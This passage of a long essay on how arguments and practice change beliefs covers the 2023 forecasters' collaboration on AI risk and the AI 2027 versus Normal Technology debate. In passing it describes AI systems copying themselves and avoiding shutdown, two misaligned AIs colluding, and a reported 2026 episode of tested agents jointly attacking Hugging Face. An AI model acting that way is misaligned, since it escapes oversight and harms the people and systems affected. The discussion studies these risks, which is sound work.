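Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, recommended this sort of immersion as a way to come to believe. In the *Pensées*, published in 1670 after his death, he argues that believing in God is the best bet because the possible gain is infinite. His imagined listener accepts the argument but complains that he still cannot believe. Pascal tells him to copy people who once had the same trouble and behaved as if they believed, taking holy water and having masses said. He says this will make the listener believe and will quieten his mind. The verb he uses for quietening, *abêtir*, literally means to make someone like an animal. The listener answers that this is what he is afraid of.

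This was shrewd psychology. The magicians did much the same without planning to, and Evans-Pritchard thought that living by the oracle had half persuaded him. Pascal could also defend the method as a route to truth, since he believed that the passions keep people from seeing what is there and that practice calms them. But Denis Diderot pointed out in the next century that an imam could say the same. Taking holy water may make you a Catholic, but another religion's practices may convert you to that religion instead. If a practice would have moved someone towards a view whether or not the view was true, the fact that it did so is no evidence for the view.

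### What ten arguments are worth

Arguments can mislead in the same way, even when each of them is fair. Suppose someone gives a view a 5% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 19. Over several months she hears ten independent arguments, and each seems to favour the view by 1.5 to 1. Together they multiply the odds by

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

which takes them to about 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. None of the ten was very strong, and yet she has gone from near dismissal to belief.

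That sum is right if she came across the ten arguments by accident. Now suppose that a skilled advocate chose them. Imagine forty considerations that bear on the question, each of which favours the view with probability 0.6 if the view is true and 0.4 if it is false, which is where the 1.5 comes from. The advocate goes through all forty and presents ten that favour it. If the view is true, she will almost certainly find ten. If it is false, about sixteen of the forty will favour it anyway, and the chance of finding at least ten is still 98%. Hearing ten arguments therefore changes the odds by a factor of

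1 / 0.98 ≈ 1.02

and the listener should move from 5% to about 5.1%.

She can recover most of what she has lost by asking about the other thirty. If 24 considerations favour the view and 16 count against it, the odds are multiplied by 1.5⁸, or about 26, and she should be 57% confident in the view. This is a good reason to do what Mill recommended and hear both sides from their own advocates.

This filtering can happen without anyone being dishonest. Magicians tell each other about the rituals that worked, and believers recommend the books that helped them. A person who learns a framework by living among its adherents will hear its best arguments many times and will mostly hear objections together with replies. The arguments may also overlap, and ten that rely on the same doubtful premise support the framework about as much as one does.

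It does not matter who chose a proof if the reader can check each step, and Kirwan was right to give up phlogiston because he could not find one experiment that the theory needed. Selected arguments can mislead in subjects where the reader cannot tell a sound argument from a clever imitation.

### The case for not listening

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay he later reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient chronology and claimed that Venus had been a comet. The book seemed obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed devastating, then the replies to them seemed correct, and so on for several rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks. Their cases seemed just as unanswerable but contradicted one another, since Noah's flood can't be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a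 change in the earth's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. If false arguments sound as convincing to him as true ones, he can't use his own conviction as evidence, so he now sides with the professors, however convincing the arguments against them seem.

Alexander thinks most people do this about most things, and that they should. He suggests that clever people who have never lost an argument may be in more danger, because they have never had to learn the habit. He offers this as one reason why so many terrorists are well educated, but that is a guess.

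The philosopher Jeremy Fantl defends a stronger position in his book *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). For him, being open-minded towards an argument means being willing to lower your confidence if you have spent time on it, find every step compelling and cannot locate a mistake. Fantl (2024), in *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind*, argues against this willingness in three steps:

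1. People can know a controversial claim even when they cannot find the flaw in an argument against it.
2. If you know something, you should do whatever it is a decisive reason for doing. If you know that a glass contains petrol, you shouldn't drink from it.
3. That an argument is misleading is normally a decisive reason not to be moved by it.

So if you know that Oswald acted alone, you know that any argument to the contrary is misleading, and you should disregard it. People who cannot refute Zeno's arguments against motion are no less sure that things move. Fantl adds that amateurs are in some ways safer than experts, because an amateur expects a specialist's argument to look flawless whether or not it is sound, and so she learns little from finding no flaw. Nathan Ballantyne objected that an amateur's sense of what is obvious is unreliable because it is untrained. Fantl answers that laypeople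 still have very good grounds for many beliefs, such as that the earth goes round the sun.

Fantl's position leaves room for learning a rival framework, since he accepts that people may engage closed-mindedly in order to understand somebody, which is roughly what Luhrmann did. He doubts that most people can do it honestly, because believers are reluctant to explain themselves to someone who has decided in advance to learn nothing about the truth from them. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks Fantl exaggerates the difficulty. Evans-Pritchard's experience among the Azande supports Fantl on this point.

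In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people use the feeling of understanding as a signal that they have looked into something enough. Anyone who can make a system of beliefs seem clearer than it is can therefore get people to stop checking before they find its flaws. Conspiracy theories are a good example, because they offer easy explanations for everything. The magicians' correspondences had some of this clarity. Kuhn had a similar feeling when Aristotle suddenly made sense to him, and his reading was probably right. Because the feeling comes with both real and false understanding, a learner can treat it as a reason to look further but not as a reason to reject the view.

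### What closing the door protects

One objection to Fantl and Alexander is that refusing to be moved protects false views just as well as true ones. A magician who thinks she knows that rituals work can use Fantl's rule to disregard Luhrmann's arguments. Fantl answers that a true rule can be misapplied. It is safe to give a dish without peanuts to someone with a peanut allergy, even though people are sometimes wrong about which dishes have no peanuts. That is a fair defence of the rule, but it doesn't help anyone use it. A cook can read the label, whereas a person with a controversial belief usually has no independent way to check whether she knows it or only thinks she does. Fantl admits that his book leaves this question to the rest of epistemology.

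Someone does better by keeping her starting views than by following arguments only if those views are right more often than her judgement picks the better side. Alexander's starting views about the Bronze Age are more reliable than his judgement because he took them from archaeologists. But most people get their starting views on religion and politics from their families, and Cohen's twins show how weak a reason that is to trust them. Alexander accepts a version of this. He is glad that some people lack his helplessness, because only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

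### Safeguards

A learner can also study the rival view thoroughly and delay her verdict. Four precautions might help, and the evidence for them is uneven.

**Writing down credences beforehand** has the best support. Michael Wolfe and Todd Williams reported in 2018 that students whose beliefs about spanking had shifted after reading a text misremembered their earlier beliefs as closer to their new ones. People often don't acknowledge interpretive drift, so without a record the learner may sincerely say that she always thought so. Writing down a judgement also makes people less likely to change it. In a 1955 experiment by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard, people judged the lengths of lines while others gave wrong answers, and those who had first written down their own judgement went along with the others much less. They would presumably also resist a correct majority, so it is safer to use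 a record to notice changes of mind than to commit to avoiding them.

There is almost no direct evidence for **equal time in a third view**. Alexander's experience with the cranks is a single anecdote, but the logic is good because the third view acts as a control. If three months with magicians and three months with evangelical Christians each move a person about as far, most of the movement probably comes from the company. Luhrmann did something similar by accident when she later studied American evangelicals for years. They moved her part of the way, as the magicians had, though the two groups' beliefs are incompatible. She wrote afterwards that she would not call herself a Christian but found herself defending Christianity.

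Some evidence supports using outside critics, though most of it comes from people who had to criticise their own position. In a later version of Babcock's mock lawsuit, she and George Loewenstein asked participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from about a third to 4%. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that real dissenters stimulated more original thinking in groups than people who were only playing devil's advocate, as Mill would have expected. The critic also has to know the view fairly well, or the learner will rightly dismiss the criticism. Libresco had hundreds of suitable critics among her atheist readers, but she told them about her conversion only after she had decided.

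**A waiting period** has some support, because many changes of opinion fade quickly, as most did for the Fox viewers paid to watch CNN. Libresco waited about six weeks to be sure of her belief, and in the meantime wrote nothing on her blog that she disagreed with. But she also kept praying the night office, so the wait could show only that her belief lasted while she continued the practice. A better test would be to stop the practice and spend the time in other company, as Evans-Pritchard did by going home. The result would still be hard to interpret, because a belief can also fade when people forget good reasons for it. It would help a learner to write down the arguments that moved her and reread them once she is away.

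## Sceptical forecasters and worried experts: eight weeks of organised argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023, twenty-two people wrote down how likely they thought it was that artificial intelligence would destroy humanity this century. They then spent eight weeks arguing with people who disagreed with them, and wrote down their estimates again. This gave them a written record and well-informed critics, both of which Libresco mostly lacked.

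The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, ran the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree agree on methods and try to find exactly where they disagree. Tetlock is known for tournaments in which people predict world events, and for the "superforecasters" whose predictions were consistently among the best. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. A slightly different team followed it with a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

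### The tournament that came first

The institute had already tried to get such people to persuade each other. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters estimated the chances of disasters and had an incentive to share persuasive arguments. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

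Scott Alexander, who wrote the essay on not listening to clever arguments, suggested that many of the entrants had barely encountered the case for AI risk before. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little for even a clever person to absorb it. Peter McCluskey, who took part, had the opposite problem. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he was unprepared to explain to intelligent doubters why recent advances were more than hype. The 2023 project partly tested whether more time and better opponents would help.

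### Choosing the two sides

Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. Nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. They found these participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and then through a wider search for safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI.

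This way of choosing sceptics made conversions less likely. Anyone the tournament had persuaded would presumably have ended it with an estimate above 1%, and so could not have joined the sceptics in 2023. The 11 who joined had already heard at least some of the arguments without being persuaded.

Participants could earn an hourly wage for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics had more to study, since the organisers asked them to read *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no equivalent programme on the sceptics' case. Everybody argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's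 views and looked for cruxes.

### How far the estimates moved

The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Estimate | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
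| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |

The gap between the medians fell from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, so it closed by about a fifth. But percentage points make differences between small probabilities almost invisible. Somebody who moves from 0.1% to 1% has become ten times as worried and has moved less than one point. Log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), avoid this, because a piece of evidence moves everyone who agrees on its strength by the same distance. The gap in log-odds was

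start: ln(0.25/0.75) − ln(0.001/0.999) ≈ 5.81

end: ln(0.20/0.80) − ln(0.0012/0.9988) ≈ 5.34

which is a fall of only 8%. At the start, the concerned group's odds of catastrophe were about 333 times the sceptics', and at the end they were still about 208 times as high. Percentage points are the better measure for someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. Log-odds are better for asking whether the two groups had come to see the evidence in the same way, and they had not.

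Even this small change had little to do with the arguments. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three said this was because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after GPT-4 was released that spring, and one of these three went from 60% to 30%. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth now expected more of the danger to come from AI taking power without causing what the project counted as a catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason.

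Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one whose estimate rose only because a typing error was corrected. The sceptics' median rose by 0.02 points but their mean fell, so it is hard to say that the group moved. The project had no comparison group that only followed the news for those eight weeks, so it could not show how much the arguments added.

Rival scientists in projects like this do not often change sides either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave answers that the researchers classified as "complicated".

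### Could each side state the other's case?

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the two groups understood each other. In a survey at the end of the project, they asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, then compared the arguments each group gave for its own view with those the other group gave for it.

The lists were similar. The sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theories about AI need support from real events. The concerned group attributed all of these arguments to them. The concerned group argued that AI was improving fast, that nobody knew how to make it reliably pursue its makers' intended aims, and that competition would make companies careless. The sceptics listed these too. One sceptic, under the alias Blake, answered in character, complaining of his own side's "smug dismissiveness"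 and saying it had no convincing reply on instrumental convergence, the argument about self-preservation that Field asked experts about.

But the researchers themselves decided that the lists matched. In a blind ideological Turing test, the concerned participants would have tried to pick Blake's answer out from genuine ones. The researchers did not ask participants whether the other side understood them, although some volunteered that it did not. They asked only about general satisfaction. Seven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied.

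The survey also tested memory more than reasoning. After two months of debate, anyone could list three things the other side kept repeating. The organisers could have set a harder test with almost no extra effort. Participants made forecasts on dozens of new questions during the project, so the organisers could have asked each sceptic to guess a concerned participant's answers, then checked the guesses.

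A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list. That argument was that humanity's survival requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one participant who made it, so it may not have been central for the rest. The omission is still unfortunate, because the argument reverses the sceptics' own leading argument.

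Some invented numbers show how much depends on it. Suppose a sceptic thinks that extinction requires six things to happen, each with a probability of 30%. Then the chance of extinction is

0.3⁶ ≈ 0.0007

or 0.07%, close to the sceptics' median. Suppose a worried expert thinks that survival requires five things to happen, each with a probability of 95%. Then the chance of extinction is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

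or 23%, close to the concerned group's median. Neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. They have split up opposite events, and a sceptic who has not noticed that survival can also be split up will think that his opponents have simply forgotten to multiply.

The sceptics also attributed to their opponents the argument that a very dangerous possibility deserves caution even if it is unlikely, an argument the concerned group made much less of. It gives someone who puts the risk at 0.1% a good reason to care about AI, but someone who puts it at 25% doesn't need it. The sceptics seem to have found the version of the concern that made most sense to them, which is roughly what steelmanning does, and a blind judge might have noticed the difference.

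### What they still disagreed about

The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity very unlikely. The concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, our own, arrived. Both are reasonable lessons from history, and the groups shared no rule for choosing which to start from. Two later scenarios, AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology, also differ on the speed of change.

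The concerned participants were also willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what this meant. One said it was too early to call it a difference of worldview, because nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects. If the group trusts them only about AI, its members may just be attached to the conclusion.

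Another reader thought that the difference came from the debate itself. People who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the record, whereas people who expect a break with it have to explain why in several steps. The first reader accepted this, but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, however good the reason for making them. He added that the superforecasters had little to lose by moving to 2% or 3%, whereas safety researchers who turn out to be right would be among the most important people in history. This is Cohen's worry applied to the safety researchers, but it also applies, less strongly, to the superforecasters, because their reputations rest on not being carried away by dramatic stories.

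The sceptics' apparent general distrust of argument was partly a demand for a different kind of evidence. Many said they would change their minds if they saw AI systems behave dangerously in the real world. The concerned group already thought the theory was good enough to act on, and was more interested in whether researchers would find a way to control the systems.

### The search for a crux

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that might settle part of the dispute by 2030. The participants spent ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them and about an hour on each of four more. For every question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was.

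Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions by how much the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. Write H for the uncertainty in a probability p:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

If the chance of a yes is c, and the person's estimate of catastrophe would become p₁ after a yes and p₀ after a no, then the question is worth

H(p) − [c H(p₁) + (1 − c) H(p₀)]

In one example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will learn to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 28%, and if it does not, she will lower it to 15.7%. Learning the answer would remove only about 2% of her uncertainty, but some of the best questions for the concerned group did no better. For half of the concerned participants, even their own best question removed less than 5% of their uncertainty, and for half of the sceptics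 it removed less than 10%.

One of the best questions for bringing the two sides together was very like Alice's. It asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median answers were these:

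| | Chance of a yes | Catastrophe if yes | Catastrophe if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.10% |
| Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |

A yes would make the median sceptic ten times as worried and leave the median concerned participant about as worried as before. The gap between them would shrink by about 40% in log-odds, far more than it did during eight weeks of argument. But for the median pair of opponents, the researchers expected learning the answer to cut the gap only from 22.7 points to 21.5, partly because the sceptics thought a yes so unlikely.

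The sceptics could not consistently have thought a yes very likely if it would have raised their estimates a lot. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of her possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities. If someone at 0.1% would go to 1% after a yes, she can give that yes at most a 10% chance, because any higher chance would put her present estimate above 0.1%. So if a question seemed likely to bring the two sides together quickly, that would be a sign that one of them was being inconsistent.

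The figures are also shaky. When the organisers asked the same question, with slightly different wording, as a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of a yes, and the median sceptic would have moved only to 0.25%. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong complained that one of the criteria was much harder to meet than the others, because copying a model that runs on specialised hardware would take a human team of engineers.

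Several popular topics made no difference to the median person on either side, including whether AI would push American economic growth above 4% a year and whether the government would require testing. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named safety researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and the sceptics would not change theirs. The median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1% if superforecasters as a group came to put the chance of extinction at 5% or more.

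Rosenberg and colleagues think it is mostly sensible to change your mind when a trusted colleague does, because she has probably seen something new. Cohen would be less comfortable with this, because a group can keep the same view for a long time if each member is waiting for the others to change theirs.

### Closer together over a thousand years

Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

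The two groups' answers were much closer when the question covered a thousand years. The organisers asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or reduce average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned, so the concerned group's odds were only about 1.6 times the sceptics'. The 80,000 Hours newsletter *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* led with the point that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in that time.

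This question differed from the main one in both its deadline and its list of disasters, so it is unclear which difference brought the groups together. The organisers also asked whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the medians were 1% and 32%. Asking about this milder disaster cut the ratio of the groups' odds from about 208 to 47, which is still very large. Most of the remaining agreement probably comes from the extra nine centuries, or from counting low well-being as a disaster.

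A reader of the institute's *Results* also objected to the project's definition of existential catastrophe, because he expected most AI takeovers to fall outside it. He thought AI systems could control nearly everything while the economy boomed and plenty of people survived, and that the definition covered only about a quarter of what he feared. The institute replied that its concerned advisers had thought the definition covered enough, and that a wider one had proved hard to judge. If he is right, the sceptics could be correct about the question they answered without having said much about the danger he feared.

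Some of the sceptics thought the name did not fit them. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying, because both were far too high. He and a concerned participant could presumably support the same safety rules while still disagreeing about the odds.

### Does learning make people worry?

Field's survey of AI experts seems to support Alexander's guess that sceptics have not met the arguments, since the least worried experts knew least about safety concepts. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (The paper's summary gives the share who had heard of it as 21%, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well.) The pattern depends on how the survey worded the question, though. Familiarity with instrumental convergence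 correlated only weakly (0.09) with agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and most respondents agreed with that whether or not they knew the term.

A handful of safety researchers could also have produced most of the link with scepticism. Their average answers are all whole numbers of sevenths, so it seems that only seven of them rated the statements, less than a tenth of the total. On a five-point scale, their agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was about 1.75 points below everyone else's. Suppose they were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence, and that within each group familiarity had nothing to do with worry. With q for their share of the sample, the correlation would still be about

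−q(1 − q) × (1.75 × 2) / (1.19 × 1.2) ≈ −0.2

where 1.19 is the spread of the answers about risk and 1.2 is a guess at the spread of familiarity. Field found −0.23. A correlation like this could appear even if no academic had ever become more worried by reading about safety.

Concern about AI risk can also lead people to learn about it, as the audience at one event suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers of 89 people to the same questions before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development was 70% afterwards. Few people who think the subject silly would have attended, so the audience's opinions are a poor guide to how learning about AI risk would change anyone else's.

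The sceptics in the 2023 project are the best evidence against the idea that learning produces concern. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, read what the other side recommended and questioned its experts. The Forecasting Research Institute found them more diligent than the worried group, as they took longer over each question and were better at meeting deadlines. Their median forecast moved by 0.02 points. Ignorance does not explain their scepticism, but it may explain other people's, because these 11 were chosen partly for having already stayed sceptical once. A clean test would survey machine-learning researchers who have never read about AI safety, pay a random half of them to study it for 80 hours, and survey them all again a year later.

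### After the project

Some of the short-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked, and both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a web page that gets some other details of the tournament wrong, reports that a follow-up in September 2025 found superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to AI benchmark results that had since occurred.

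The sceptics' low estimates of AI risk rested partly on the assumption that the world changes slowly, but AI had improved at mathematics faster than they expected. Even so, they could still be right that it would be hard for AI to kill everybody.

The institute's more recent figures are more about AI timelines than AI risk. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it asked when AI would outperform a very good professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median superforecaster said 2047 and the median expert 2050. So the superforecasters no longer expect it later than the experts do, though the two sides in 2023 had not disagreed much about when powerful AI would arrive either.

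That survey took place in April and May 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. This is the kind of event the sceptics had asked for, a real system behaving dangerously, and METR is the organisation named in their crux. It still falls short of the crux, which requires models to copy themselves, gather resources and avoid being switched off, so a sceptic who said in 2023 that only all three would change his mind can reasonably wait.

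Nobody seems to have published new estimates from the 11 sceptics since the attack. It would be easy to ask them the original question again and compare their answers with the old ones. The median sceptic has said that he would move to 1% if METR reported all three abilities. If METR ever does, the sceptics' new estimates would be useful evidence of whether people can predict what will change their minds.

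## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: two groups of authors who misread each other

The sceptics and worried experts of 2023 agreed on the question they were debating. In April 2025 two other groups published accounts of the future of AI, coincidentally two weeks apart, and they have since had trouble agreeing on what they disagree about. *AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and the blogger Scott Alexander. *AI as Normal Technology* is an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

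### The two positions

*AI 2027* forecasts that AI systems will become good enough at AI research to improve their own successors, with each generation speeding up the next. This loop ends in superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than any person. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the Princeton essay, Alexander puts the start of the loop two to ten years away. In the worst version of the scenario, the United States and China each rely on an AI that does not share its makers' aims, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. *AI 2027* offered its title year as a plausible date for all this, somewhat earlier than its writers thought most likely.

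Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI with electricity and the internet, which also transformed society. They think AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, and that deployment is slow however fast the models improve. Narayanan's example is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric generator and left everything else alone, which did not work. They took about 40 years to learn that electricity could deliver power wherever they needed it, so they could rearrange the building around an assembly line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most cognitive tasks eventually, and they want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

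The word "normal" has caused a lot of confusion. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that it does not mean mundane and that he and Kapoor are not AI sceptics. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter of the same name, they said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They kept "normal" to distinguish their view from that of people who treat AI as an exception to everything known about technology.

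### Asking for 2035

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that each side has a worldview whose parts reinforce one another: assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, tools for reasoning, predictions and possibly values. This is very close to what Kuhn's readers would call a framework.

For example, Narayanan and Kapoor say the *AI 2027* authors often ask them what the world will look like in 2027. They answer that it will look much like 2025. The questioners then ask about 2035 or 2045 and treat the lack of a detailed answer as a defect. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that writing such scenarios makes sense only to someone who already holds the *AI 2027* worldview. In their own worldview, the future depends heavily on what people and institutions decide, so their thesis is partly advice.

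Alexander complained that he could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability for transformative AI by any date. They had compared their position with that of someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully plan for an industrial world but not for electricity. Alexander took the gap between industrialisation and electrification, 50 to 100 years, as their timeline, but said this was a guess. He then tried "to live in their world" and asked what people should do about a crisis that might be 25 or 200 years away. He thought they should still prepare, as earlier generations should have prepared for antibiotic resistance.

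Alexander made a real attempt to reason from the rival view, but he only partly succeeded. He adopted his opponents' dates but kept his own belief that a crisis comes at the end, whereas they say nobody can usefully describe what happens that far ahead.

They were not quite consistent about this, though. By November 2025 they were saying that for at least the next 50 years there will be many jobs in which people outperform the best AI. That is a dated forecast, much like the one Alexander had asked for, and they could make it without abandoning their worldview.

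### Human ability and the savanna

The guide's main example of the two groups talking past each other concerns two predictions from the original essay. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought human performance at both was already close to the limit that chance allows.

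Alexander answered that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nobody benefited from doing well in forecasting contests, so he saw no reason for the limit to lie at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor were baffled, because they had devoted a section of their essay to arguing that biology does not limit human ability. They think people's abilities come from what they have learned and the tools they use, including AI. They asked whether Alexander thought a savanna-dweller brought to the present could predict elections.

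Their complaint is fair about the savanna passage but not about the whole reply. Alexander also wrote that forecasting keeps improving as methods and tools improve, from the pundits of 1980 to superforecasters and then to teams of superforecasters with software. He quoted the clause about automated tools and praised them for including it. He used this history to ask why anyone would place the limit at today's level, but admitted in a footnote that it might happen to be there.

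Some simple mathematics separates the two claims. Forecasters are often scored by the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. If the best probability that anyone could reach with the available information is p, and a forecaster says f, her expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is the error that nobody can avoid, and the second is her own. Suppose the information supports 70% and she says 60%. Her expected score is 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, so a forecaster who used the same information perfectly would beat her by only 0.01. If better polling raised the supportable probability to 90%, a forecaster who used it well would score 0.09. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the second part is already small for good teams, and that large gains come from better data, which people can use too. Alexander doubts that the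 second part is so small, and someone on his side could add that a more intelligent system would get more out of the same data.

Researchers could test this by giving a strong team and an AI system the same questions and information. They would first have to decide whether the team may consult the AI. A team that can consult it is unlikely to do worse than the AI, as long as the team knows when to copy its answer. The essay's prediction mentioned only "simple automated tools", but the guide counts AI among the tools that make people intelligent. If the prediction allows the team to use AI, it would be very hard to refute.

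The misreading went both ways. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that AI's role in research would grow gradually, with no single discontinuous moment when systems begin to improve themselves. Alexander replied that his group agreed, because its model contains no discontinuities, only curves that become very steep. He compared them to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. Yet in July 2026 Narayanan was still describing recursive self-improvement, the loop in which AI improves AI, as a possible "discontinuity". Alexander also denied that his group wants to ban openly released models while leaving companies' own models alone, a policy he thought the essay had attributed to people like him.

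*AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from 2026, gives a reading similar to Alexander's. Its writer said that he found Alexander's reply only after posting his own, and that the two overlapped a great deal. People who start from the same assumptions seem to raise the same objections.

### Whether the two sides sort things differently

If this is incommensurability in Kuhn's sense, we would expect the two sides to use some of the same words for different kinds of things. Three words are the obvious candidates.

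| Word | Narayanan and Kapoor | *AI 2027* authors |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Poorly defined across species; in people, it includes learning and tools | A real quantity, vague only in close cases |
| Capability | What a model can do, the first of several steps towards any effect on society | What a system can do, including helping to remove obstacles to its use |
| Power | The ability to change one's environment, which people can choose not to give to AI | Something a superintelligent AI could gain whether or not people meant it to |

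Alexander defends his use of "intelligence" with a joke paper from 2017, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. He thinks Mozart was just as clearly more intelligent than a tree shrew, and that an AI may one day be as clearly more intelligent than Mozart.

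"Tool" and "agent" look more like Kuhn's "planet". Narayanan and Kapoor class AI systems as tools, along with cranes and spreadsheets. *AI 2027* classes advanced AI systems as agents, along with people. The two classes share some members and neither contains the other, which the no-overlap principle forbids within a single lexicon. The classes also carry different expectations. You protect yourself from a misused tool by securing whatever it might damage, so Narayanan and Kapoor recommend email filters against phishing. An agent may be working against you, so Alexander draws an analogy with espionage, where an agency with excellent computer security still has to worry that its own staff are spies.

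The resemblance to "planet" is only partial, however. *AI 2027* agrees that today's systems mostly function as tools, but expects later ones to be different. Both sides therefore understand what it would mean for an AI to have its own aims, and they disagree about whether future systems will have them. This is more like Priestley and Lavoisier's disagreement over whether mercury is a compound.

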